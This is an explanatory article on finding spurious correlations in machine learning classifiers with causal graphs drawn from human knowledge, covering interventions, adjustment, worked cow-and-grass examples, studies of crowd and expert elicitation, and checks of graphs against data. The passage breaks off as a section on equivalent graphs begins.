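# Using human causal knowledge to find spurious correlations in machine learning models

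## Spurious correlations, causal graphs and interventions

A machine learning classifier learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs, each with the right answer attached. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This procedure does not identify which part of a photograph makes the label correct. If most of the cows in the training set stand on grass, green pixels help to predict the label "cow", and the classifier may depend on them. It will then do well on ordinary farm pictures but badly on a picture of a cow on a beach.

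The grass is a typical example of a *spurious correlation*, an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but that the task gives no good reason to rely on. The data alone do not show that grass is the wrong feature to use, but people know it is because they understand something about why cows and pastures appear together in pictures. One family of methods uses this causal knowledge. Annotators name the *concepts* in the data and say which ones cause which others. A concept is any property a person can name in an input, such as an object, a colour or the tone of a review. Researchers combine the answers into a diagram and use it to estimate how much each concept changes the *model output*, which is the trained model's prediction rather than the true label.

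Recent models still rely on spurious correlations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Qwen3.5-9B was right 59.8% of the time overall, but only 47.5% of the time in the worst of four groups, which differed in whether the object and its usual surroundings were present. When the researchers removed the object and left the surroundings, an unmodified model still answered that the object was present in 56% to 65% of cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious patterns from realistic question-answering tasks and finds that even the best of fifteen such models often relied on them. In both studies the researchers built the test images to provoke the error, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use.

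### Three patterns of arrows

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether a picture contains grass. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) stresses that leaving out an arrow between two variables also asserts that neither directly affects the other.

To understand causal graphs, a reader mostly needs to know three small patterns. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Causality for Machine Learning* (2020) explains two of them with business loans. Unemployment reduces consumer spending and causes borrowers to default, so spending and defaults correlate even if neither affects the other. Unemployment is a *confounder*, a common cause of both. If an analyst looks only at months with the same unemployment rate, the correlation disappears.

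A *mediator* is the middle variable in a chain, through which a cause produces part or all of its effect. For example, a recession raises unemployment, which raises defaults. Recessions and defaults are therefore correlated, and if recessions affect defaults only through unemployment, holding unemployment fixed again removes the correlation.

A common effect, which statisticians call a collider, works the opposite way, because conditioning on it can make unrelated causes correlated. A firm's credit score and the number of creditors' claims on its property may be unrelated, yet both affect whether it defaults. Among firms that did default, the two become correlated. If a defaulter had an excellent credit score, the claims on its property are the more likely cause.

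| Pattern | Arrows | Do A and B correlate with C left free? | Do they correlate with C held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | A ← C → B | Yes | No |
| Mediator | A → C → B | Yes | No |
| Common effect | A → C ← B | No | Yes |

The first two rows have the same entries, which illustrates the general difficulty that different graphs can fit the same data equally well. The last row matters to anyone who assembles a dataset. For example, cows and grass might occur independently in 1,000 photographs, with 250 for each combination. If a picture agency files a photograph under "rural" when it shows a cow, grass or both, and someone builds a training set from that file, half of the grassy pictures in it will contain a cow, and all of the grassless ones will. The filing rule alone creates a strong negative correlation between cows and grass.

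Confounding is the more common worry, and it also occurs in data other than photographs. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes it in language-model agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and keep notes on earlier tasks. In a simulated household, the task type "heat and place" leads the agent to retrieve old notes that mention a microwave. It also determines the correct next action, going to the microwave. The agent can then end up going to the microwave whenever the word appears in its notes.

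Statisticians have traditionally called correlations spurious if they arise by chance or through a third variable, without one thing causing the other. This definition is too broad for machine learning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which correlate because the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. The correlation is spurious by the traditional definition, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might still do fairly well because the common cause is stable.

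### Setting a variable instead of observing it

A bank may want to know how interest rates affect defaults. The default rate among firms it charges 9% interest differs from the default rate it would see if it charged every firm 9%, because it chose 9% for those firms based on what they were like.

Imposing the rate is an *intervention*: setting one variable to a chosen value while leaving the mechanisms behind the others as they are. On the graph, an intervention erases every arrow that points into the variable and touches nothing else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this surgery, as *Causality, mediation and time* recounts, and writes it with a "do" operator, so that E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y after someone has set X to x. The *average causal effect* of a variable X with two values is then the mean change in the outcome when an intervention switches X from one value to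 the other:

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

Goyal and colleagues define a concept's effect on a classifier in essentially this way, with the concept as X and the model output as Y.

In medicine or economics nobody can observe the same patient or firm under both values at once. Experimenters get round this by assigning X at random, which balances everything else across the two groups on average. Where they cannot, they turn to *adjustment*: they estimate the effect within groups that share the same values of chosen variables Z, and then average over the groups. In symbols:

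E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

The ordinary observed average differs from the adjustment formula only in its weights. It weights each group by P(Z = z | X = x), the group's share among cases observed to have X = x, while the adjustment formula uses the group's share of the whole population. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two because much of the confusion about which features matter to a model comes from using the wrong weights.

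According to Bulbulia, the formula gives the causal effect only if three conditions hold. First, no variable in Z may be an effect of X. Second, Z must block every "back-door path", meaning any route between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Third, each value of X must occur in every group, because an empty cell has no average. Researchers can check the third condition in the data, but whether Z meets the first two depends on the arrows, and so on whoever supplied them.

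### One graph for the data, another for the model

Auditing a classifier involves two causal graphs that people easily confuse. The first describes how the data came about. For example, a farm setting puts cows and grass in the same photograph, and the cow causes a human labeller to type "cow". The second describes what drives the model's output. A model relies on a spurious correlation when the graphs differ in a particular way, for example, when grass has no arrow to the label in the first graph but a strong arrow to the output in the second.

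Janzing and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, even where the relation in the outside world runs the other way (a disease causes the symptoms from which a program predicts the disease). Their simplest example is an algorithm with two inputs that returns the first and ignores the second. If the two inputs are always equal in the available data, the second predicts the output perfectly. A common way of scoring features, which fills in missing inputs with averages conditional on the known ones, therefore gives the two inputs equal credit. With interventional averages, the second input correctly gets zero. Adjustment on recorded cases would fail here because the data contain no case in which the inputs differ. The solution is to run the algorithm on a combination of inputs that never occurred.

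In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) join the two graphs by placing the model's prediction in the diagram as a node, next to features that humans have annotated, such as "has a curved beak" for a bird or fluid around the lung for a chest X-ray. They allow the content of an image to cause the prediction, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that the resulting graph is a deliberately coarse approximation. The classifier computes its answer from pixels, and the researchers assume that a handful of named features can stand in for those pixels.

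A model does not necessarily learn a spurious correlation that is present in its training data. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small networks on artificial data and controlled how often a misleading association held. When the true feature was easy to learn, ordinary training was robust until about 99% of the examples came from data with the association intact. When the true feature was hard to learn, smaller networks relied on the misleading feature more than larger ones did. When the true feature was not enough to determine the label, larger networks were more susceptible, especially if few examples broke the association. These were toy problems, and the exact thresholds will not carry over to real images, but the results are reason enough to test whether a model relies on a correlation instead of inferring it from the training set.

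### Cows and grass, worked through

Take 1,000 images and two models that try to say whether a picture contains a cow.

| Images | Number | First model says "cow" | Second model says "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 400 | 95% | 95% |
| Cow without grass | 100 | 95% | 55% |
| Grass without a cow | 100 | 5% | 45% |
| Neither | 400 | 5% | 5% |

The first model ignores the background entirely, but an auditor who only sorted the images by grass would not guess this. The model labels 385 of the 500 grassy images "cow" (380 of the 400 cows and 5 of the 100 empty meadows), a rate of 0.77. It labels 115 of the other 500 "cow", a rate of 0.23. The difference of 0.54 arises entirely because cows are more common in the grassy images.

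Suppose the scene causes both cow and grass. The graph then has a back-door path, grass ← scene → cow → output, which adjusting for the cow blocks. Grass makes a difference of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 among pictures with a cow and 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 among pictures without one, so the average causal effect of grass is 0.

If the arrow instead runs from grass to cow, because cows go where the grazing is, the cow becomes a mediator. It is now an effect of grass, so estimating the total effect means not adjusting for it, and no back-door path remains to block. The total effect of grass is therefore the raw difference, 0.54. The images, the model and its thousand answers are the same as before, so the estimate changes only because the assumed direction of the arrow has changed.

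Both figures are calculated correctly, but they describe different interventions. The 0.54 applies if someone sows grass, waits for cows to arrive and then takes photographs, while the 0 applies if someone paints grass into a finished picture. Even with the arrow from grass to cow, an analyst can recover the second figure by asking for what *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* calls the "controlled" direct effect, the effect that remains when an intervention holds the mediator constant. Someone auditing a classifier nearly always wants to know the effect of painting in grass. An annotator who is thinking about farms may, in good faith, draw the graph for sowing it, and the audit will then wrongly report a fault in the model.

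The second model does rely on grass. Its adjusted effect of grass is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 among pictures with a cow and 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 among those without, so 0.40 overall. The raw comparison gives 0.85 against 0.15, a difference of 0.70, which overstates the effect by 0.30. The model is right on 87% of these 1,000 images, which might not raise concern. If the proportions were swapped, so that 400 pictures showed a cow without grass and 400 showed grass without a cow, its accuracy would drop to 63%, while the first model's would stay at 95%.

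Different parties are responsible for different inputs to the 0.40 figure. The rates in the table were measured on the model, while people who know about cows supplied the arrows. Someone also assumed that nothing else, such as bright daylight, both tends to accompany grass and makes the model more likely to predict "cow".

Sometimes researchers can skip the adjustment and intervene on the picture, because they can test a model on the same case before and after a change. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, started from 757 photographs and used an image generator to replace an object with one that rarely appears alongside the others, producing 1,387 edited pictures. They then tested vision-language models on the original and edited pictures. One model, Kimi-VL-A3B, recognised the remaining objects 91.0% of the time before the edit and 85.6% after it. When asked about absent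 objects that usually accompany the replaced one, it answered correctly 75.2% of the time before and 85.4% after, because it was less likely to hallucinate them once the replaced object was gone. Another model, LLaVA-onevision-7B, scored almost the same before and after on that second test (94.8% and 95.0%). Xu and colleagues drew the causal graph behind the benchmark themselves, without asking annotators. They also acknowledge that an edit only approximates a clean intervention, because the generator can leave unnatural seams or damage neighbouring objects. They discarded poor images by hand, which reduces that risk but does not remove it.

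### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

One tempting statistical definition of spurious features treats any feature that carries information about the label by itself as suspect. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts from a definition of this type, in which an attribute is spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the label's probability. It then tests which of those attributes the trained model relies on. Gardner and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that in language understanding all simple correlations between individual words and labels are spurious, because context can always reverse what a word contributes.

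*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines that idea with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a dish, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. The task is to say whether the sentiment is positive, which depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

In the first case, reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the two opposite combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. At α = 0.6 the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the same proportions as in the cow and grass images, and 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" does not change the label, so a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it. In another town α could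 be negative, and a model that has learnt to rely on the word "pizza" would fail there.

Conversely, a feature can be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would change the label. For example, a dataset might contain four kinds of sentence in equal numbers: "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", which are negative. The word "delicious" occurs in one positive and one negative kind, so by itself it carries no information about the label. The same is true of the negation, yet changing either one flips the sentiment.

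The second case needs an exact balance that real text will almost never have. In a grammar of realistic size, nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree, so a purely statistical definition will flag nearly everything. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge to determine which correlations matter. The argument rests on a constructed example, which is enough to show that the two properties don't always occur together.

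The same paper describes two problems for anyone who plans to ask people for causal graphs. First, the direction of the arrow between text and label is open to dispute. If a reviewer feels pleased and then writes, the sentiment causes the text, but if an annotator reads the text and assigns a label, the text causes the label. Second, causal reasoning does not settle every complaint about what a model learns. Many researchers object when a model treats negation as a sign of one particular label, but not when it treats "delicious" that way. In the toy grammar both words affect the label in the same way, so neither the correlations nor the arrows give a reason to treat them differently.

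### What people mean by "spurious"

People can use domain knowledge to identify spurious correlations only if they agree on what "spurious" means. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 machine learning papers, analysed 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers rarely use the word in its causal sense. They identified four other senses, and do not regard the list as complete. Researchers may call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it does not generalise to new data, because a human would not use it, or because relying on it does harm.

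Often all four objections apply at once. In a 2018 study of pneumonia detection, Zech and colleagues found that their model had learnt to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia vary between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, relying on it fails at a new hospital, no doctor would use it for diagnosis, and the resulting error could harm a patient.

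In other cases, a correlation may be spurious in one sense but not another. A program that screens job applications could imitate human recruiters faithfully, including their prejudices, which would make it acceptable in terms of human-likeness but unacceptable in terms of harm. Online abuse mentions minority groups unusually often, and this correlation is fairly stable, but a filter that relies on it will delete harmless posts by members of those groups. No correlation could hold in every conceivable dataset, so judging generalisability requires specifying which new data count.

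An annotator asked only "Is this feature spurious?" may answer any of these questions, and two annotators who disagree may have answered different ones. The instructions need to specify which sense is meant. The definition at the start of this section ("no good reason to rely on") is closest to relevance, but annotators could still disagree about what counts as a good reason.

### The procedure in outline

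The methods differ in many details but follow the same sequence. People first name the concepts that occur in the data. They then draw the arrows between them, or answer questions from which researchers can draw the arrows. Asking people for their causal beliefs and recording them is called *elicitation*. Some projects also use *causal discovery*, in which an algorithm infers a graph, or a set of possible graphs, from the data. Researchers then use the graph to estimate each concept's average causal effect on the model's output, either by adjustment over existing inputs or by editing inputs and running the model again. Finally, they compare these effects with what people accept as a reason for the answer. If grass shifts the model's output for "cow" by 0.40 and nobody accepts grass as a reason to call something a cow, the researchers have found a spurious correlation that the model uses.

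## How people are asked for causal graphs, and how accurate their answers are

The direction of a single arrow changed the outcome of the cow and grass audit. Whether to trust such an audit therefore depends on how researchers ask annotators about the arrows and how often people answer correctly.

Researchers usually choose the list of variables before they ask annotators for a causal graph, so annotators can't draw an arrow from a confounder that isn't on the list.

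### Question formats

In the simplest format, an annotator looks at one pair of variables at a time and says that A causes B, that B causes A, or that there is no link. Covering every pair of n variables takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 3 for three variables, 28 for eight and 666 for 37. Each question is quick, and different people can answer different ones.

When annotators judge each pair of variables separately, their answers can contradict each other. An annotator may say that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A. Each answer may seem plausible by itself, but together they form a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. *Structural elicitation for BNs* (Nane, 2017) lists the number of loop-free graphs: 25 for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10^18 for ten. Three variables allow 27 combinations of pairwise answers, so only two contain a loop. Five variables allow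 59,049, and just over half contain one. People don't answer at random, so they will contradict themselves less often than this, but the risk grows quickly with the number of variables.

Annotators must also understand that an arrow means a direct effect. Asia, a standard teaching example, has eight arrows between eight medical variables, including smoking, bronchitis and shortness of breath. But in 18 of its 28 pairs of variables, one affects the other directly or indirectly. Someone who knows the medicine perfectly may say that smoking causes shortness of breath, which is true, but in Asia it does so only by causing diseases. An annotator who drew arrows for indirect effects as well would add ten to the correct eight.

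Another format avoids this problem by asking only whether A lies anywhere upstream of B. *Causal Learning Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a template that asks for a rating from −10 (B is clearly upstream) to 10 (A is clearly upstream), with 0 for no clear order. The rating records confidence as well as direction. Sorting can also reduce the number of questions. If the answers are consistent and every pair has an order, 17 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank eight variables, instead of one for each of the 28 pairs. But an order doesn't determine which pairs are joined by an arrow, so eight variables in a fixed order are compatible with 2^28 graphs, or about 268 million.

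Knowing the causal order of the variables may be enough for an audit. Adjusting for every variable that comes before a concept in that order blocks every back-door path, as long as no common cause is missing from the list. But adjusting for many variables splits the data into many groups, some of them empty.

Annotators can also draw the whole graph at once. This lets them see each arrow in context, and the software can block a loop as soon as they draw it. But a missing arrow is ambiguous, because the annotator may have rejected it or never considered it.

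In the last common format, annotators receive an existing chain of causes and effects and insert, delete or reorder its terms. This suits networks too large for anyone to draw, but early contributors influence what later ones think about.

| Format | Questions for eight variables | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 28 | Loops, and indirect causes recorded as arrows |
| Upstream order | 17 to 28 | The order does not determine the arrows |
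| Whole graph | One long task | Overlooked arrows look like rejected ones |
| Editing a chain | As many rounds as the budget allows | Early suggestions persist, and merged chains can form loops |

Lin and colleagues argue that the order format works better when people are unreliable. Wrong answers about order tend to contradict other answers, so researchers can find them, whereas a wrong answer about an arrow goes straight into the graph. The argument is reasonable, but it is not an experimental comparison of the formats.

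### Combining several annotators

Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Dora, judge how the variables "farm", "grass" and "cow" affect each other. Ana thinks farmers sow grass and cows go where the grass is. Ben agrees that cows go where the grass is, and thinks people set up farms where there are cows. Dora agrees with Ben that people set up farms where there are cows, and with Ana that farmers sow grass.

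| Pair | Ana | Ben | Dora | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm and grass | farm → grass | no link | farm → grass | farm → grass |
| Grass and cow | grass → cow | grass → cow | no link | grass → cow |
| Cow and farm | no link | cow → farm | cow → farm | cow → farm |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the arrows that the majority drew form a cycle. The estimated effect of grass depends on which of the three graphs the analyst uses. For the model that ignores the background, Ana's and Ben's graphs both give grass a total effect of 0.54 on the model's output. In Dora's graph, the cow is a common cause of the grass (by way of the farm) and the model's output, so the analyst adjusts for the cow and gets 0.

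Lin and colleagues describe two ways to combine people's causal judgments. The first builds one graph per person and then merges the graphs. A natural rule is to pick the loop-free graph that disagrees with the three annotators on the fewest pairs in total. Here that rule produces a three-way tie. Removing any one arrow from the circle gives one of the annotators' own graphs, which disagrees with each of the other two annotators on two pairs, for a total of four. Merging finished graphs also discards any doubts the annotators had while drawing them.

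The second way keeps every answer and treats it as noisy evidence about one underlying graph. Suppose Ana answered 90% of test questions correctly and Ben and Dora 60%, with everyone's errors split evenly between the two wrong options. If cow and farm have no link, the probability of the three answers on that pair is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the cow causes the farm, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. Ana's answer therefore outweighs the other two. Multiplying across the three pairs, and treating all 25 loop-free graphs as equally likely beforehand, gives Ana's graph a probability of 77%.

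Lin and colleagues' full model also has a term for the difficulty of the question. If the question about cow and farm is so hard that everyone guesses, its answers carry no information. Answers to the other two questions still favour farm → grass → cow, and the ban on loops then excludes an arrow from cow to farm. That leaves a tie between an arrow from farm to cow and no link.

Lin and colleagues tested a simpler weighting on five simulated experts, who compared pairs of variables from a medical network with 37 variables. One expert was good, three were moderate and one was poor. Giving more weight to the more accurate experts recovered the causal order more clearly than a plain average did. The researchers knew how accurate each simulated expert was because they had set it, but they would have to estimate the reliability of real people. They could do this with questions whose answers are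 known, or by measuring how often each person agrees with everyone else, though measuring agreement overrates people who share the majority's mistakes.

### How often people are right about single links

Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks*, tested the one-pair format on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected 17,556 answers from 726 workers about 350 pairs of terms. 85 pairs came from a benchmark of established causes and effects, and 90 came from a word-association study in which people had named the first related word that came to mind. The rest were made by shuffling the terms in those pairs. Besides the usual three answers, workers could say that something else caused both, which let them report a confounder missing from the list.

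The majority called 80% of the established pairs causal, but also 40% of the shuffled ones. Berenberg and Bagrow counted a pair as causal whichever direction the workers chose, so the 80% overstates how often the crowd would have drawn the right arrow. Some shuffled pairs may happen to be related, so the 40% may overstate its errors. If the two rates applied to a graph like Asia, the crowd would find about 6 of the 8 real arrows and add 8 false ones.

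For spurious correlations, the word-association pairs are the most worrying, because the majority called about 80% of them causal too. Berenberg and Bagrow point out that people may think of causes and effects when asked for a related word, so some of these links may really be causal. But an annotator who mistakes association for causation makes the same error the audit is supposed to find in the model.

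In *Understanding Human Judgments of Causality* (2019), Kazama, Suhara and colleagues had 60 annotators each judge 60 pairs of variables from scatterplots without variable names, after seeing nine solved examples. The researchers discarded the least accurate third of annotators and split the rest into "experts" and "non-experts" by score. The experts' majority vote was right on 60.0% of pairs and the non-experts' on 43.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The experts were chosen by their accuracy on the same 60 pairs, so some were probably just lucky, and the 60.0% is likely too high. We can learn little from this about people who know what the variables mean, but it suggests that annotators contribute mainly through their knowledge of the world, since they did not read causation especially well from the data.

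Lin and colleagues gave 20 participants written descriptions of the variables in the Asia graph, but not the graph itself, and asked them to judge pairs of variables. Some participants gave extreme ratings throughout, while others varied from question to question. Participants broadly agreed on some questions and were divided on others. These differences support modelling people and questions separately. The results don't show how well a crowd would recover the Asia graph, because they describe the strength and spread of the ratings, not their accuracy.

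Even when researchers publish an accuracy figure for such a network, it can be misleading. Someone who answered "no link" to all 28 pairs in Asia would be right about 20 of them, or 71%, without identifying a single cause. Counting missed arrows and false arrows separately is more informative.

### From links to a large network

Asking about pairs becomes impractical when the list is long. In a second experiment, Berenberg and Bagrow let workers supply the terms as well as the links. Workers first proposed and ranked starting causes, such as poverty and ambition. Others then extended the top eight into chains by suggesting effects and voting on them. Finally, 96 workers edited chains drawn at random from the growing collection. The researchers merged all 1,567 chains into one network of 394 terms and 1,329 links.

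A network of that size has 77,421 pairs. Single-pair answers had taken 68 seconds on average, so asking about each pair once would have taken over 1,400 hours. Editing a chain took longer than answering about one pair, but only 59 seconds per link. Workers spent more time on longer chains and made edits further along them, which suggests that most read the whole chain.

The merged network contains loops, so it is not a causal graph in the strict sense. For example, "discovery causes knowledge" appeared in 57 chains and "knowledge causes discovery" in 64. Loops of three terms were far more common than in randomly rewired networks with the same number of links per term. Some of these loops probably describe real feedback, since discoveries produce knowledge that leads to further discoveries. To represent feedback without a loop, researchers would have to split the variables by time, such as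 into knowledge this year and knowledge next year, but the workers had no way to make that distinction.

Berenberg and Bagrow had no true graph to compare the network with, so they asked 114 new workers about 100 pairs from it. Most approved of the existing links, including those that few chains contained. They also approved of most pairs that were two steps apart with no direct link. The researchers suggest that many of these may be real links that nobody had added yet. They could equally be indirect causes that the workers accepted because the question did not exclude them. The check measures whether one crowd agrees with another, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with known facts.

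### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it keeps

Combining people's answers helps when their mistakes are independent, because most people won't share one person's slip or odd theory. If each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of 11 people will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 people about 98%.

If a common misconception lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, adding people makes the majority less accurate. The majority of 11 is right 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%. Weighting the answers doesn't solve this. If Ana, Ben and Dora all say that grass causes cows, the joint model favours that arrow over "no link" by 162 to 1, even if all three got the idea from the same television programme.

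In *Belief Miner*, Salim, Hoque and Mueller (2024) looked for shared misconceptions about climate change. In a first study, 94 workers each built three networks of five links. Five experts, two of them from the research team, gave every possible link a credibility score from 0 to 3. The correlation between the number of workers who drew a link and its credibility score was 0.40. In a second study, with a simpler interface and 101 other workers, it was 0.63. Of the 92 links with enough votes to display in the second study, the crowd rated 47 higher than the experts did, 26 lower and 19 the same.

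The improvement from 0.40 to 0.63 is hard to interpret because Salim and colleagues changed the interface and part of the worker pool at the same time. They also began to screen out unreliable workers, partly by flagging those who had at least three of five links with a credibility of 0. They reviewed flagged workers by hand and kept those whose networks formed a coherent story. Still, removing people partly because they disagree with the experts tends to raise measured agreement.

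The workers' most striking misconception also shows how much depends on wording. In the first study, the links from "increasing solar radiation" to higher temperatures or more intense heatwaves received 95 votes. The best-supported version of the full chain from fossil fuels, through emissions, carbon dioxide and trapped heat, averaged about 24 votes per link. Salim and colleagues classify the solar links as an illusion because solar radiation is not increasing. But a worker may have meant that more sunshine would warm the planet, which is true. An arrow in a causal graph describes what would happen if X increased, not whether X is responsible for what is happening now. In the second study the solar links received only 5 votes, so the first study's result did not replicate.

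Confidence ratings were of limited use. Workers were somewhat less confident about networks with false links, and Berenberg and Bagrow's workers were less confident about shuffled pairs. But in both climate studies, more than half of the confidence ratings were high even though most networks had an average credibility below 2.

Salim and colleagues suggest that later versions of the tool could address shared misconceptions, for example by showing annotators where others disagree, letting them review each other's networks, or giving them short scientific texts on the links in question. These remedies would help only if someone in the group knows the right answer or the texts contain it. Otherwise researchers need a source outside the group, such as people who learnt about the subject in a different way, or data that can rule out some of the arrows.

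### Training, discussion and screening

The Delphi method is an established way to let people learn from each other without just following the most outspoken person. Participants answer anonymously, receive the others' answers and revise their own, often with a facilitator who collects the results. A system called BARD applies this method to causal Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. At each step, participants must submit their own work before they can see anyone else's.

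Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people to work either in BARD teams of six to nine members or alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, they worked on three reasoning problems modelled on intelligence analysis. The teams did better on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. The scores don't measure how accurately people drew causal arrows. Assessors marked written reports, including probability estimates and justifications, and the problems stated the necessary probabilities. The teams also differed from the individuals in having colleagues, different software and different training.

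An earlier experiment by the same group addresses the question more directly. According to Korb and colleagues' summary, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues, in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, asked people with previous experience of BARD to choose the variables and arrows for a problem. The participants then rated structures that supposedly came from their group, but that the researchers had selected from ones collected beforehand from similar participants. When the participants revised their own structures, these improved by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can improve a graph when they see alternatives, but weaker evidence that a real group would provide equally useful ones.

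Trained annotators can agree closely when asked a narrow question. *iTAG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a system that generates texts with known causal graphs. To compare these with real texts, Wang and colleagues sampled 500 texts from each of three collections (medical, financial and legal). Eleven trained annotators marked which listed concepts directly caused which others according to each text, and the majority vote decided. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, was 0.79. The annotators therefore disagreed about a fifth as much as they would have by chance. Wang and colleagues still needed a fixed rule for removing any loops from the graph that the majority votes produced.

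That figure measures agreement about what a text claims, and the annotators could all look at the same text. To audit an image classifier, annotators would have to explain how cows and grass come to appear together, without a document that contains the answer. They would probably agree less often, and even if they all agreed, they could all be wrong.

All of these projects also need ways to detect careless or dishonest answers. Researchers can test whether annotators understood the instructions, repeat a question later to see whether the answer changes, or count how often a person's answers form loops. Questions with known answers are a more direct check, but researchers should not use the same questions to measure accuracy, as happened in both the scatterplot experiment and the second climate study. Screening can also remove useful answers if it treats unusual beliefs as carelessness, because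 an annotator who disagrees with everyone may be the only one who knows about a confounder.

### Vetted experts or a broad crowd

Those who prefer vetted experts argue that causal knowledge is scarce and that adding uninformed people only adds error. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* describes how experts are consulted in medicine, and argues that their knowledge combines many sources, so it can supplement a small local dataset and help to interpret it. Medical experts usually have no training in causal inference, so a causal modeller works with them to put their knowledge into the right form and point out gaps. This takes time, but the modeller can ask a doctor whether an effect is direct, which rarely works well in a web form.

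Lin and colleagues argue for asking many people rather than a small panel, because nobody knows all of a large subject and a small panel builds its own biases into the graph. Their example is a lung specialist who knows everything about smoking but nothing about the diseases a traveller might bring home. If many people each contribute the part they know, the combined graph could be better than any one person's. Their proposal depends on working out who is reliable on which topics, and they don't suggest that a crowd can replace data.

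The studies partly support both positions. Crowds distinguish real causes from random pairs, but they accept too many links, and the climate results suggest that crowd members make some of the same errors. Experts are better placed to avoid popular misconceptions, although a panel trained in the same tradition can share misconceptions of its own. None of these studies tested a vetted panel and a broad crowd on the same graph with a known answer, so the size of the experts' advantage is unclear.

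For an audit, knowing how the data came about matters more than expertise in the subject. Almost anyone can explain why cows and grass appear in the same photograph. In the pneumonia example, the technician who placed the metal token would have been a more useful annotator than a crowd, who would not know what the token on the X-ray was, or a lung expert, who might never think to list it.

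## How a causal graph is checked against data

Checking a causal graph against the dataset can reveal some errors that the whole crowd made. The data can show that an arrow is missing, but often can't show which way an arrow should point.

### Testing a missing arrow

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. When a graph has no arrow between two variables, it implies that they are independent among cases with the same values of certain other variables. Matching cases on a variable's direct causes is always enough, because the variable is then independent of everything it doesn't affect. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) calls this rule the causal Markov condition and surveys the statistical tests for conditional independence.

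Ana, one of the three annotators in the previous section, drew farm → grass → cow, with no arrow between farm and cow. If her graph is right, photographs with grass should contain cows about as often when they come from farms as when they come from elsewhere. The same should hold for photographs without grass. Someone could check this by recording which of the 1,000 photographs of cows and grass come from a farm.

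| Photographs | Number | With a cow | Without a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, on a farm | 400 | 324 | 76 |
| Grass, elsewhere | 100 | 76 | 24 |
| No grass, on a farm | 100 | 23 | 77 |
| No grass, elsewhere | 400 | 77 | 323 |

Overall, 69% of the farm pictures contain a cow and only 31% of the others do. Among grassy pictures the gap shrinks to 81% against 76%, and among grassless ones to 23% against 19%. To see whether chance could explain what remains, an analyst compares each count with the count to expect if farms made no difference. Since 80% of all grassy pictures contain a cow, 320 of the 400 grassy farm pictures should, and 324 do. The usual measure of the total discrepancy is

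χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The grassy pictures contribute 16/320 + 16/80 + 16/80 + 16/20 = 1.25. The grassless ones contribute 9/20 + 9/80 + 9/80 + 9/320 ≈ 0.70, for a total of 1.95. If farm and cow are independent given grass, the total exceeds 5.99 in only 5% of datasets. The total here is well below that, so the data give no reason to doubt Ana's graph.

Ben drew grass → cow → farm, which implies that farm and grass are independent given cow. But among pictures with a cow, 81% of those with grass come from farms, compared with only 23% of those without grass. The total discrepancy is 248 for both Ben's graph and Dora's, which is cow → farm → grass. The three graphs tied when the annotators' answers counted equally, but Ana's fits the photographs best.

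### Graphs that fit the same data equally well

Other graphs pass the same check as Ana's. The two links in her chain can be directed in four ways, and three of these, including hers, imply the same independence. The last column below gives the total effect of grass on the output of the background-ignoring model from the first section.

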